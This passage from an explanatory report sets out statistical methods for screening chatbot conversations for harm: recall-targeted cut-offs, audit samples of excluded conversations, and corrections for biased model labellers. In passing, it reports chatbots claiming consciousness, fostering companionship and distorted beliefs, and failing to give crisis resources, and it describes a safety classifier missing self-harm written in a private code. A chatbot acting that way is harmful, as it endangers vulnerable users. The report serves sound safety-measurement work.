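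The losses are probably much greater after the first exchange. The researchers also searched 55,207 conversations of two to five exchanges whose first exchange was clean. The domain filter judged each new user message alone. It passed only 9.6% of second messages, because most follow-up questions look like requests for information. A rejection also ended the search of that conversation. For example, a user might open with "I had a lonely weekend" and then ask, "What should I do about it?" The filter rejects the second message because, read alone, it is a plain question, and no model checks the reply or anything the user writes afterwards.

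Of 102,521 later exchanges, 6,406 passed the domain filter, and Claude Opus 4.6 confirmed a violation in 264. The program also excluded an exchange when it couldn't read the domain filter's answer. This happened 119 times, mostly because the model had replied to the user instead of judging the message.

In another *EUDAIMONIA* experiment, Huang and colleagues had a language model play the user and continue 90 of the test conversations for three more exchanges, with three different chatbots. When the first reply was clean, the chatbot later showed the behaviour in question in 45.9% of cases. The team had picked these openings because they tend to provoke such behaviour, so the figure doesn't indicate how often this happens in ordinary traffic. It does suggest that a clean first reply is a weak reason to stop searching.

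### The case for requiring positive evidence

The best argument for this design is that it lets researchers do studies that would otherwise be impractical. OpenAI could run its filtered classifiers on millions of conversations, but its unfiltered ones only in a small trial.

Privacy is a second reason. The screener still processes every conversation, but the later stages extract much more personal detail, and this design uses them only where a sign of the harm justifies it. The pasta user's file contains no entry on whether he is seeking affection, because no classifier checked for this. Anthropic likewise describes privacy as central to its 2025 study of emotional conversations, which started from a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations. The benefit is greatest when people read what the screener passes on. In OpenAI's study, no human read those conversations, and the classifiers stored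 only categories.

People can also check every item in a short queue, as the *EUDAIMONIA* team could with its 368 final candidates. At a minute each, that is about six hours, while the 110,233 conversations that Anthropic's screener passed on would take one person about 230 eight-hour days. But a search for positive signs can still produce more than people can review. Akpinar and colleagues tried their detectors on data from *DelusionEval* (2026), which draws on the chats of people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. They hand-checked all 91 flagged pairs from a public set of 177 replies, and 96.6% of the two-stage system's flags were correct. For a larger set of 6,237 replies, they found a full check infeasible.

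These savings depend on how strong a sign of harm a conversation must show to be reviewed. The domain filter in *EUDAIMONIA* passed 39% of English conversations, more than five times the 7.35% that Anthropic's screener passed, even though Anthropic's screener defaulted to review. Casual chat is a very weak sign of harm, and WildChat contains a lot of it. Researchers who want fewer conversations to review have to require a more specific sign, and they will then miss more harmful conversations.

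### Harms without an obvious sign

The main objection is that some harms show no signs that a screener could detect. The domain filter in *EUDAIMONIA*, for example, would discard requests from users who had Claude write their romantic messages, because it treats such requests as writing tasks. Huang and colleagues cite a lawsuit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, which alleges that ChatGPT contributed to a teenager's suicide. By their account, he first used it for homework and only later began to confide in it. Their filter would drop a conversation that opened with a homework question, whatever followed.

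Signs may also appear late in a conversation. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) quotes Anthropic's finding that long coaching or counselling conversations "occasionally morph into companionship". A screener can still catch this if it reads the whole conversation, as OpenAI's top-level classifiers do, instead of stopping at the first unremarkable message.

According to the two-stage system's own detections in the larger set from *DelusionEval*, a chatbot that had just shown one of the eight behaviours was roughly four to seven times as likely as usual to show it again in its next reply. This repetition helps a little, because a screener that misses one reply may catch the next. But if it misses a reply because it fails to recognise the behaviour in that style of language, it will probably miss the next one for the same reason.

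Defenders of the design can answer that the first questions need not be about the harm itself. OpenAI's top-level classifiers look for broad themes that often accompany pet names or claims of sentience, and a single yes is enough to run the relevant sub-classifiers. The broader the themes, the closer the design comes to reviewing by default. If the themes were as broad as Anthropic's grounds for review, the two designs would differ mainly on conversations that show no listed sign but are not clearly benign, such as the nursing-home comparison.

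This answer works for harms that arise in emotional conversations, but not when a user with no apparent troubles asks out of curiosity whether ChatGPT is conscious and ChatGPT says yes. EmoClassifiersV1 has a sub-classifier for exactly that claim, but it would not run on this conversation because none of the five themes is present. Phang and colleagues validated each classifier on a small set of internal examples and do not report how many such cases the top-level filter excludes. OpenAI could estimate the number from the trial data. It has already run 53 unfiltered classifiers on those 31,857 conversations, so it could also run the original 20 sub-classifiers on all of them and count what the filter would have dropped.

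## Setting the cut-off to meet a recall target

Researchers can't tell from an instruction to default to review whether a screener will catch 99% of harmful conversations or 80%. The screener in *Who's in Charge?* kept almost 90% of the moderate and severe cases in the team's test, but it had no cut-off the researchers could lower to reach 95%.

To meet a recall target, researchers can use a numeric cut-off instead of relying on wording. The screener scores each conversation, and the researchers choose a cut-off that meets the target with a stated confidence. For example, if they ask for 95% recall with 95% confidence and repeat the whole procedure many times with fresh samples, the true recall should fall below 95% at most one time in 20. The right target depends on how much worse a miss is than a needless review.

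The score can be a 0 to 100 rating from a language model, the probability the model gave to the answer REVIEW, or a count of votes over several runs, as Stamatis and colleagues did with four runs. The recall guarantee holds even if the score isn't a realistic probability or separates harmful from harmless conversations badly. With poor separation, the procedure sets a lower cut-off and sends more conversations to review.

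### Recall targets in legal review

Lawyers have long worked with recall targets. One side in a lawsuit may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection too large to read, so software ranks the documents and reviewers work down the list until they have found a target share of the relevant ones, such as 80%. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) note in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that courts have sanctioned parties for missing their stated targets.

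A common practice was to label a random sample in advance and stop the review once reviewers had found the target share of the sample's relevant documents. Lewis and colleagues show that this stops too early on average. Suppose every document in a huge collection is relevant, the target is 50%, and the sample contains ten documents. Reviewers stop at the fifth sampled document, which on average lies 5/11 of the way through the collection, so the expected recall is about 45%.

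Their own rule builds in a margin by requiring recall in the sample to be above the target. For 80% recall with 95% confidence, reviewers must find all the relevant documents in a sample that contains 14, or 21 of 22, 28 of 30, or 135 of 158. The rule also works for choosing a cut-off in a classifier's ranking, which is what a screener needs to do.

### Choosing the cut-off

For a screener, the procedure has four steps:

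1. Draw a random sample of conversations from the corpus and label each one. This is the *calibration set*.
2. Have the screener score the harmful conversations in it.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on recall for each possible cut-off, and choose the highest cut-off whose bound still meets the target. A higher cut-off sends fewer conversations to review.
4. Freeze the screener and the cut-off, and run them on the whole corpus.

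The bound in the third step allows for luck. If *k* of the *n* harmful conversations score at or above the cut-off, the observed recall is *k*/*n*, but a worse screener might have done as well by chance. The *Clopper–Pearson bound*, *L*, is the recall at which a result at least this good would have a probability of only α, here 5%:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *L*ⁱ (1 − *L*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summing from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*

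If the true recall were below *L*, the chance of a result this good would be less than 5%. With 100 harmful conversations in the calibration set, a cut-off that misses one of them gives an *L* of 95.3%. A cut-off that misses two has an observed recall of 98%, but its *L* is 93.8%, which is too low for a 95% target. To meet that target, the researchers must set the cut-off no higher than the second-lowest of the 100 scores.

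Researchers can try many cut-offs on the same data without invalidating the recall guarantee, as trying many options usually would, because recall can only fall as the cut-off rises. With 100 harmful conversations, the cut-off is the second-lowest score, whatever the scores are. But researchers who keep rewording the instructions and rechecking against the same labels will eventually find a version that does well on those examples by luck, so they need fresh labels once they have settled on the wording.

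### Fifty-nine harmful conversations

If the screener misses none of the *n* harmful conversations, the formula shrinks to *L*ⁿ = α. The smallest calibration set that can support a recall target *T* must therefore satisfy:

*n* ≥ ln α / ln *T*

For 95% recall at 95% confidence this gives 58.4, so the researchers need 59 harmful conversations. At a prevalence of 0.076%, the rate of severe reality distortion potential in *Who's in Charge?*, they would have to label about 77,600 randomly drawn conversations to find that many.

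| Recall target (95% confidence) | Harmful conversations needed, with no miss | Random labels at 0.076% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 18,400 |
| 90% | 29 | 38,200 |
| 95% | 59 | 77,600 |
| 98% | 149 | 196,100 |
| 99% | 299 | 393,400 |

A sample of 77,600 conversations contains 59 harmful ones on average, but it could contain fewer. To have a 95% chance of getting at least 59, the researchers would have to label about 95,000. Opus rated 110,233 conversations in the whole study, so calibrating the screener for this one scale could have required nearly as many labels as the second stage. The labels would also have helped to estimate prevalence, since a random sample includes conversations that the screener would exclude.

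Fifty-nine is also the minimum. With so few harmful conversations, the cut-off has to be set at the lowest score any of them received, so a single odd conversation or mistaken label can lower it. Lewis and colleagues saw this effect in simulated reviews of a collection divided into 805 batches. For one hard category, in the worst of 100 runs with 14 relevant documents in the sample, review stopped only after 759 batches. Larger samples allow a few misses and make such runs less likely. For a 95% target, one miss is allowed once the sample contains 93 harmful conversations.

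But a larger random sample does not always reduce the total amount of review. In the rarest category that Lewis and colleagues describe in detail, 0.24% of documents were relevant, so reviewers had to read about 410 irrelevant documents for each relevant one in the sample. The smallest sample required the least total review, partly because the software ranked the relevant documents so well that overshooting the target added little work. If 0.076% of conversations are harmful, reviewers must read about 1,300 harmless ones for each harmful one in the sample.

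Researchers can use the same arithmetic to test a screener that outputs only EXCLUDE or REVIEW. If it marks every conversation in a random sample of 59 harmful ones REVIEW, they can claim a recall of at least 95%. But even a screener with a true recall of 99% would pass this test only 55% of the time.

*Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) also points out that a guarantee on recall does not guarantee precision. A team that can review only a fixed number of conversations may prefer to control false positives instead, as *ConformalGuard* (2026) does for filters that catch phishing or toxic text. This is much easier to calibrate because harmless examples are plentiful. But when that study aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%, ordinary methods of setting the cut-off missed the target by 1.2 percentage points on average, and by 3.0 points for a classifier based on Claude. In a corpus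 of a million conversations, 3.0 points would mean about 30,000 extra reviews of harmless conversations.

### Getting by with fewer labels

Calibrating on a more common harm would require fewer labels. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one conversation in 300, so finding 59 cases would mean labelling about 17,700 conversations. But the guarantee would then cover only vulnerability, and a screener that recognises distress well may still be poor at recognising a confirmed delusion.

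A second way is to collect harmful examples from elsewhere, such as user reports or conversations written for the purpose. This assumes that the screener scores them much as it scores the harmful conversations in the corpus. That assumption might fail if the examples lack a kind of conversation that the corpus contains, as Akpinar and colleagues' generated replies lacked Replika's role-play.

A strong language model can also do the labelling. This makes 77,600 labels affordable for a large company, but the guarantee then covers only what the model labels as harmful, so the calibration doesn't account for any kind of harm the model misses.

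The most developed method is to label mainly the conversations that the screener scores as suspicious. *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (Kang, Gan and colleagues, 2020) introduces a version of this for searches with a recall target, a limited number of labels and a maximum probability of failure. In one of its examples, biologists had about nine months of video of flowers and wanted to find at least 90% of the frames with hummingbirds, which made up less than 0.1% of the total.

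Their program draws each item with a probability that depends on the square root of its score. An item scoring 0.81 is nine times as likely to be drawn as one scoring 0.01. If it turns out to be a hummingbird, it counts one-ninth as much, which corrects for the uneven sampling. The program also spreads a tenth of the sampling weight evenly over all items in case the scores are misleading.

Kang and colleagues tested ways of choosing a cut-off on 50,000 photographs, 50 of which showed hummingbirds. They allowed labels for 1,000 photographs, so a plain random sample would contain one hummingbird on average. Choosing a cut-off from such samples without a confidence bound gave recall as low as 20% when the target was 90%. Their method missed its targets no more often than permitted.

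That guarantee is exact only as the sample grows without limit. In *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025) tested Kang and colleagues' method on the same photographs, after relabelling groups of 100 consecutive images in the ranking as positive, including the 100 with the lowest scores. At worst, the method missed its target in more than 75% of runs, although the permitted rate was 10%. A harm that the screener does not recognise would similarly leave a cluster of harmful conversations at the bottom of the ranking.

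Zeighami and colleagues' own method, BARGAIN, decides when a cheap model's answers can replace those of an expensive model or a human. Its strict version guarantees the recall target for samples of any size, but it can be useless when positives are rare. With 400 random labels and a 90% target, its precision on the hummingbird photographs was 0.1%, the same as the prevalence of positives, so it had in effect returned everything. The team also proved that any method that favours high-scoring items when it samples, and guarantees its recall target on every possible dataset, must have low precision when positives are few.

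BARGAIN therefore has an optional, weaker guarantee. It first looks for the range of scores in which at least a minimum share of items are positive (2% in the main tests), then guarantees recall only within that range. The table shows its precision at a 90% recall target, with 400 labels and a permitted failure rate of 10%.

| Dataset | Share positive | Kang and colleagues | BARGAIN, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
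| Hummingbird photographs | 0.1% | 90.3% | 97.8% |
| City relationships in text | 2% | 13.2% (missed target) | 28.0% |
| Employee relationships in text | 2% | 11.1% | 22.0% |
| Wikipedia discussions | 25% | 45.9% | 50.9% |
| Court opinions | 59% | 77.5% | 82.0% |

The relaxed version met the target on all eight datasets in the study. It assumes that hardly any positives have low scores, which was true of this data. When the researchers raised the minimum share to 5% for the city relationships, recall began to fall below the target. The assumption is risky for rare harms because the relaxed guarantee does not cover harmful conversations that the screener scores as benign.

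### Dividing the target between two stages

The recall of the whole pipeline can be lower than the screener's, because the second-stage classifier may miss harmful conversations that the screener catches. Suppose each stage catches 95% of harmful conversations when tested separately. Together they catch between 90%, if they never miss the same conversation, and 95%, if they always miss the same ones. If their errors are independent, they catch 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. Testing each stage separately doesn't show how much their misses overlap.

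Counting misses is simpler. A harmful conversation can be lost only once, so the losses at each stage add up to the total, even when the stages make similar mistakes. Researchers who will accept ten misses per 100 harmful conversations could allow six at the screener and four at the second stage. Allowing more misses at the screener reduces the number of second-stage ratings, while allowing more at the second stage lets researchers require stronger evidence and report fewer false cases.

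In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) divide such an allowance among six stages. They try to stop AI agents early when the agents are going to fail at crafting items in a text game or finding products in a simulated shop. The more serious error is to stop an agent that would have succeeded, so "recall" here is the share of otherwise successful attempts that are allowed to finish. After each of the first six rounds, a simple classifier predicts failure from the model's internal activations.

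The team sets each cut-off with a Clopper–Pearson bound. A program then tries 46,656 ways of dividing the allowance and picks the one that saves the most computing while keeping recall two percentage points above the target on separate data. With a 90% target, the best results saved 60.2% of generated text in the game and 54.9% in the shop. Giving every stage an equal allowance saved only 8.3% in the same game setting.

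Average recall stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the target in all 24 configurations, but this is not guaranteed. To get a guarantee, Ruan and colleagues would freeze the whole system and test it once on new data. If it failed, they would stop no agents, which for a screener would mean sending every conversation to review.

Testing the whole pipeline once takes fewer harmful examples than certifying each stage separately. Showing that the pipeline meets a 90% recall target takes only 29 harmful examples if it misses none of them, but a pipeline with a true recall of 95% would catch all 29 only 23% of the time.

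Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, set a separate error limit for each stage and test each stage against its limit. Three language models of increasing size try a question in turn, and each either answers it or hands it on. Only one model's answer is accepted, so the shares of questions each model gets wrong add up to the total, just as misses do. The system is used only if every stage meets its limit on new data. With a total limit of 45%, all three stages passed on three sets of test questions, with observed shares of wrong answers of 16.7%, 23.7% and 35.0%. The strictest total limits that passed were 35%, 30% and 40%, far too loose for missing at most one harm in ten.

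Theirs is also a weaker kind of guarantee, because it limits the average error over many possible calibration sets without ensuring that any particular calibration will probably succeed. A screener would need fewer labels for this kind of guarantee. If researchers set the cut-off at the lowest score among 19 harmful conversations, the next harmful conversation has a one in 20 chance of scoring lower, so average recall is at least 95%. Finding those 19 takes about 25,000 random labels at a prevalence of 0.076%. But with 19 examples, the researchers can be 95% confident only that their own screener's recall is above 85%.

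None of the three teams (Zeighami's, Ruan's and Sun's) tested its method on screening conversations for harm. The statistics carry over to any task, but the savings depend on how well the scores separate positives from negatives. Recognising a conversation that is slowly distorting someone's beliefs is harder than recognising a hummingbird.

### When traffic changes

All these guarantees assume that the conversations being screened resemble the calibration set. AI traffic changes often, as companies release new models and users find new uses for them. In feedback data from Claude users, *Who's in Charge?* found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The researchers could not tell why, but one possible explanation is a change in which users gave feedback.

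A rise in prevalence alone does not invalidate a cut-off, because recall depends only on how the screener scores harmful conversations. If there are more of them but they look the same, the same share will pass. The guarantee fails when harmful conversations start to look different. Kang and colleagues chose cut-offs for 95% recall using all the labels in one set of images, then applied them to altered or later images. Recall fell to 89% on street video from another day and to 54% on photographs with artificial fog.

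The usual remedy is to recalibrate regularly. When Kang and colleagues used a limited number of new labels from the changed data, average recall rose to 96% on the video and 100% on the foggy photographs. Ruan and colleagues also advise updating the classifier and its cut-offs with newly labelled data after such a change.

For rare harms, repeating the 95% calibration every month with random samples would take more than 900,000 labels a year. Monitoring the overall distribution of scores takes almost no work, but harmful conversations are too few to shift it visibly. Sampling by score requires fewer labels, but it relies on the old screener's scores, so it will probably miss a new kind of harmful conversation that the screener scores as benign.

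## Estimating harm from samples of both passed and excluded conversations

To estimate how common a harm is, researchers can label random samples of both the passed and the excluded conversations, using the screener only to decide how densely to sample each group. For this purpose, the screener doesn't need to recognise every new kind of the harm.

Survey statisticians require every conversation to have some chance of selection. If a group of conversations has no chance, researchers have to assume its rate of harm. *Who's in Charge?* in effect assumed a rate of zero.

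Jerzy Neyman, a statistician, described the basic design in 1938 as double sampling, which means taking a cheap measurement of many items and an expensive one of a few. Here the screener first sorts the corpus into groups, or *strata*, and the researchers then label a random sample from each stratum. They estimate the overall rate by weighting each stratum by its size:

estimated rate = Σ *W*ₕ × *p*ₕ

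*W*ₕ is the stratum's share of the corpus and *p*ₕ is the share of its labelled conversations that are harmful. With *n*ₕ labels in each stratum, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = Σ *W*ₕ² × *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / *n*ₕ

(This assumes that the screener has read the whole corpus. If it has read only a sample, the sizes of the strata are uncertain too, which adds a term.)

Suppose a screener passes 100,000 of a million conversations and excludes the other 900,000. Researchers label 1,000 from each group and find 20 harmful conversations in the passed sample and one in the excluded sample. The estimated rate of harm is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.29%, with a margin of error of about 0.20 percentage points. The one harmful conversation in the excluded sample represents 900 conversations and accounts for four-fifths of the variance. If the researchers forgot the weights and divided 21 by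 2,000, they would report 1.05%, more than three times the weighted estimate.

### Keeping an enriched sample apart

*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had to avoid the same mistake. It studied ten people's conversations with an AI companion and looked for messages that depend on something said before the current exchange. These messages are rare, though not harmful. In a random sample of 1,169 messages, 40 (3.4%) needed earlier context. To get more examples, the team had a model search all the remaining messages and kept the 364 usable cases that a second check confirmed.

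Combining the two samples gives 404 out of 1,533, or 26%, almost eight times the rate in the random sample, so the team never pools them to calculate a rate. The search can still be used to estimate the rate if the denominator includes every message it covered. That gives 364 out of 11,369, or 3.2%, which is close to the random sample's figure.

The estimated rate depended more on the definition than on the sampling method. When Behnam and colleagues left out messages whose reference was still visible on screen, the rate in the random sample fell from 3.4% to 1.3%.

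The paper's data also show that a group that looks safe may not be. Before any checks, a lightweight routing rule classified 173 messages as needing no earlier context, but 63 of these turned out to need a specific earlier exchange, and another 20 needed a stored fact about the user. The 63 can't be read as a 36% miss rate for ordinary traffic, because the 173 come from both samples, and the paper's other counts imply that at least 36 of the 63 came from the enriched one, where every message needs earlier context.

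### Dividing the labels between strata

For a fixed budget, the most precise estimate comes from dividing the labels between strata by this rule, known as Neyman allocation:

*n*ₕ ∝ *W*ₕ × *S*ₕ / √*c*ₕ

*S*ₕ is the spread within the stratum, √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)), and *c*ₕ is the cost of one label. Large strata get more labels, and so do strata that mix harmful and harmless conversations. Strata with more expensive labels get fewer, but quadrupling the reading time only halves a conversation's chance of selection.

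In *Who's in Charge?*, about 1,140 of the 110,233 passed conversations had severe reality distortion potential. If the screener missed one severe case in ten, there would be about 127 more among the 1,389,164 excluded conversations. If every label also costs the same, Neyman allocation assigns 46% of the labels to the passed stratum and 54% to the excluded one, so each passed conversation is about 11 times as likely to be labelled as an excluded one. This design needs less than a third as many labels as a simple random sample of equal precision. Almost all of that saving comes from sampling the passed stratum more densely, since sampling both strata at the same rate would be hardly better than ignoring the screener.

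The rule requires researchers to know the rates before they start. If a small pilot finds no harm among the excluded conversations, the estimated spread is zero and the rule allocates no labels to that stratum, so researchers should set a minimum number of labels for every stratum. Even with 10,000 labels in this example, the 5,400 or so from the excluded stratum would contain an average of 0.5 severe cases. Finding one would raise the estimated total by about 260 conversations, so the usual margin of error is only a rough guide.

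If the screener gives scores, researchers can divide the excluded conversations by score and sample the borderline ones more densely. *Disclosed Human-Capital Disruption and Firm-Specific Risk* (2026), a study of how companies talk about disruption to their workforces, did this with excerpts from company calls. An excerpt had to contain workforce vocabulary and score at least 0.65 to pass the screen. The study classified 250 excluded excerpts, sampled by score range, and weighted each range by its size.

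Of the 50 sampled excerpts that scored from 0.30 to 0.45, 12 (24%) described a disruption, close to the 29% of passed excerpts that the study's classifier flagged. This range held only 5.3% of the excluded excerpts, so it added about 1.3 missed disruptions per 100 excluded excerpts. A separate test of the classifier covered only material that had passed the screen, so it could not measure these losses.

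### How large an audit sample has to be

Researchers who have a label for every passed conversation need an audit sample of only the excluded ones. If the harm is rare, this sample will most likely contain no cases. By the *rule of three*, if *n* randomly chosen excluded conversations contain no cases, the rate of harm among all excluded conversations is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20, which is used because a higher rate would produce a sample with no cases less than one time in 20.

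The table illustrates the rule with the volumes in *Who's in Charge?*, assuming that the 1,140 severe cases found were identified correctly and that the audit finds no severe cases.

| Excluded conversations labelled, no case found | Misses still possible | Lowest recall still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6,950 | 14% |
| 3,000 | 1,390 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 420 | 73% |
| 36,600 | 114 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 42 | 96% |

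Even if an audit of 3,000 conversations finds no missed cases, the screener could still have missed more cases than it caught. The audit would also be easy to pass, since a screener that missed one case in ten would have about a 76% chance of a clean result.

Showing that the screener missed at most a tenth as many cases as it found takes about 36,600 labels. Setting a cut-off for 90% recall takes a similar number, 38,200 random labels, because both samples have to be large enough to contain a few rare cases. Even with 36,600 labels, the audit is likely to find no missed cases only if the screener does much better than the one-tenth target. For an 80% chance of finding none, the screener could have missed no more than about eight cases in the whole corpus.

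The audit size needed depends on the claim. *Who's in Charge?* claims that severe reality distortion potential occurs in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. That would still hold with about 360 misses, so an audit of about 11,600 conversations that found no cases would support it. Having Claude Opus 4.5 audit either 11,600 or 36,600 conversations would be affordable, since even the larger number is a third of what it rated in the study. Human labels would cost far more, and people would have to read private conversations that the study's design kept from them.

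Stamatis and colleagues applied the rule of three to real data. Their audit of 20,000 conversations found three in which the chatbot Ash gave no crisis resources to a user who talked about self-harm, but clinicians had checked only the conversations that the LLM judge flagged. The separate random sample of 600 contained no such failure, which puts the upper limit on the rate at 0.5%, or 100 conversations in 20,000. That limit is sound, but it is more than 30 times the number found.

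The team also calculated a narrower range by dividing the three failures by the judge's recall. That gives three if recall is 100%, and about 5.5 if it is 54%, the bottom of its confidence interval. This assumes that the judge is as likely to catch conversations Ash mishandled as the others, which may not be true when users write in unusual language. One user wrote about self-harm in a private code of shapes and colours, and Ash's safety classifier did not react to later messages that used only the code. The judge and the chatbot could both fail on such messages.

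Reviewers may also read a conversation less carefully if they know that a screener has already excluded it. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which picks out the mental-health conversations in an OpenAI test set on health, therefore mixed 150 excluded conversations with the others its clinicians reviewed. The clinicians saw them all in random order, without the screener's labels. Even if none of the 150 had been wrongly excluded, the miss rate could still be 2%, so a sample of this size can reveal a poor screener but is too small to confirm that one is very good.

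A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then reread all the remaining excluded conversations, and the ones it flagged as clear or possible harms went to a new blinded review. This can recover far more misses than a sample of 150, but it doesn't measure how many remain, because both models may miss the same conversations.

### Correcting a rate for known errors

Researchers can also try to estimate a rate without searching the excluded conversations, by counting flags and correcting for the detector's known errors. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

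true rate = (*q* − (1 − *s*)) / (*r* − (1 − *s*))

*q* is the share of conversations flagged, *r* is recall and *s* is specificity. The numerator subtracts the false alarms expected if every conversation were harmless, and the denominator allows for the harms that the detector misses. In the first section's invented corpus, where *q* was 1.0098% and *r* and *s* were both 99%, the formula gives the correct rate of harm, 0.01%.

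For rare harms, a small error in the specificity changes the result greatly. If the researchers believed the specificity was 99.01% instead of 99.00%, they would estimate a rate of 0.02%, twice the true rate. With 98.98%, they would estimate a negative rate. To measure specificity to within 0.01 percentage points, they would have to label about 3.8 million harmless conversations, nearly four times as many as the corpus contains.

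The formula works better for more common harms, but not always well enough to be worth using. The judge in Stamatis and colleagues flagged 482 of the 20,000 conversations, or 2.4%, in at least three of its four runs. Using the judge's measured recall of 100% and specificity of 99.2%, the formula estimates that 1.6% of conversations include talk of suicide or self-harm. Varying the specificity over its confidence interval gives estimates from about 0.5% to 2.1%. The 600 human labels alone give a range of about 0.4% to 2.2%, so the formula barely narrows the range, even before allowing for the uncertainty in recall.

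### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the same labels. A model labels every conversation, and people label a small random sample. The researchers measure how far the model's labels differ from the human ones in that sample, and use the difference to correct the model's average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator in this form:

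estimate = λ × (average model label on the conversations without human labels) + average of (human label − λ × model label) on those with them

The weight λ controls how much the model's labels count. When λ is zero, the estimate is the average human label. For any λ chosen in advance, the estimate is right on average even if the model is badly biased, because the second part removes the bias that the first part adds.

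Applied to the figures for Ash, a λ of 1 gives an estimate of 1.6%, no more stable than before. The λ that minimises the variance is about 0.55, and it gives 1.3% with a margin of error of about 0.55 percentage points. That is roughly the precision of 1,250 human labels, from only 600. (The sample contains just six positive cases, so the true margin is less certain than this suggests.)

The correction is necessary. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, also calculated each result without the correction, treating the model's labels as correct. In every application, the resulting confidence interval missed the true value. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a related planning error. Researchers who count model labels as human labels will think their study can detect smaller effects than it can, and will collect too few human labels.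 If the model's labels carry no information, the study needs as many human labels as it would without a model.

In small samples the method can make an estimate worse. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the version that chooses λ from the data beats human labels alone only if the model's labels correlate strongly enough with the human ones. For normally distributed data, the correlation must be at least 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of human labels. With 600 human labels the minimum is 0.04, well below the correlation of about 0.74 that Ash's judge reaches.

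Harm is harder to estimate in an excluded stratum. If the screener outputs only EXCLUDE or REVIEW, every excluded conversation has the same model label, so the label can't correlate with harm within that stratum and the estimate depends entirely on the human labels. A numeric score would help if it is higher for the missed harms. Running the second-stage classifier on a larger random sample of the excluded conversations would also help.

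*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for using several models of different cost under one budget. The method sends each item to a suitable set of models, then samples human labels in proportion to the remaining uncertainty. A team with a cheap screener and an expensive second-stage classifier must also choose which models to run on each conversation and which conversations to have people label.

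*Design-based supervised learning* uses a similar correction and allows for unequal chances of selection, provided that the researchers know them. A model predicts the label of every conversation, and the researchers estimate the number of harmful ones as follows:

estimated number = Σ prediction + Σ (human label − prediction) / π

The first sum covers the whole corpus and the second only the labelled sample. A conversation's chance of selection is π, so an error found in a conversation with a 1 in 100 chance counts 100 times. The researchers can sample the excluded stratum at as low a rate as they like, but if π is zero for any part of the corpus, the estimate can't be corrected for errors there.

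### When the errors follow a pattern

Researchers often want to compare rates, for example between topics or over time, and an overall correction can make those comparisons worse. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found this with 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had labelled. A small Claude model, Haiku 5.5, labelled the same comments for toxicity. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related form, and 51% of those with four or more such words.

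Replies deep in a thread address other people more often, so Haiku's false alarms become more frequent with depth. Toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply under Haiku's labels, but falls by 0.12 points under the crowd's.

Correcting the trend for Haiku's overall error rates made this worse. The standard correction divides the trend by recall minus the false-positive rate, which is always less than one, to restore a real trend that random errors have flattened. Here the trend was false, and the correction enlarged it from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

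A simpler case shows why. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6, with equally many comments at each depth. A model flags 80% of toxic comments, and its false-positive rate is 5% at depth 0 and rises by one point per level. The share of comments it flags therefore rises by 0.9 points per level. Its average false-positive rate is 8%, so the correction divides 0.9 by 0.72 (0.80 − 0.08) and gives a rise of 1.25 points per level, although the true trend is zero.

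Yue and Vance repeated the correction for 471 combinations of model, dataset and trend or association, simulating 500 validations with 2,000 human labels each. For 89% of the combinations, the corrected 95% interval contained the true value in fewer than 90% of the validations.

The same thing could happen in a study of chatbot harms if, for example, the second-stage classifier gave more false alarms in conversations about relationships than in those about work. Overall agreement with human labels would not rule this out. But the particular bias may not carry over, because the word "you" did not make Haiku flag more harmless turns in a set of conversations between people and chatbots.

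The remedy is to choose which comments people label based on the comparison being estimated. Yue and Vance's program, Threadsafe, samples most heavily from comments that could change the estimated trend and whose labels are hard for it to predict. It then weights each correction according to the comment's chance of selection, as design-based supervised learning does. It also draws at least a tenth of each main round of labels uniformly at random, so a model's confident mistake can't reduce a comment's chance of selection to zero.

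In simulated audits with 1,000 to 8,000 labels, Threadsafe's 95% intervals contained the true value 94.9% of the time. Its intervals for the trends were about three-quarters as wide as those from design-based supervised learning with a uniform sample. About 1,000 labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend, but 8,000 were not enough to distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no change.

Rare harms would be a harder test, because even the rarest label in these audits applied to about 7.5% of comments, roughly 100 times the rate of severe reality distortion potential in *Who's in Charge?*.

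## How a default to review changes the balance of errors

An audit sample can show how many harmful conversations a screener misses, but researchers still have to decide how many misses to accept. That depends on how much worse a miss is than a needless review. If they can express that as a ratio, they can calculate how likely harm must be for a conversation to be worth reviewing.

### The threshold for review

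Let *p* be the probability that a conversation is harmful. Excluding it is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of exclusion is *p* × C_miss. Reviewing it is a waste only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of review is (1 − *p*) × C_review. Review is the cheaper choice when:

*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_review

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > C_review / (C_review + C_miss)

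If a miss is as bad as 10 needless reviews, the threshold for review is 1/11, or about 9%. If it is as bad as 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so researchers don't have to estimate how bad either error is on its own.

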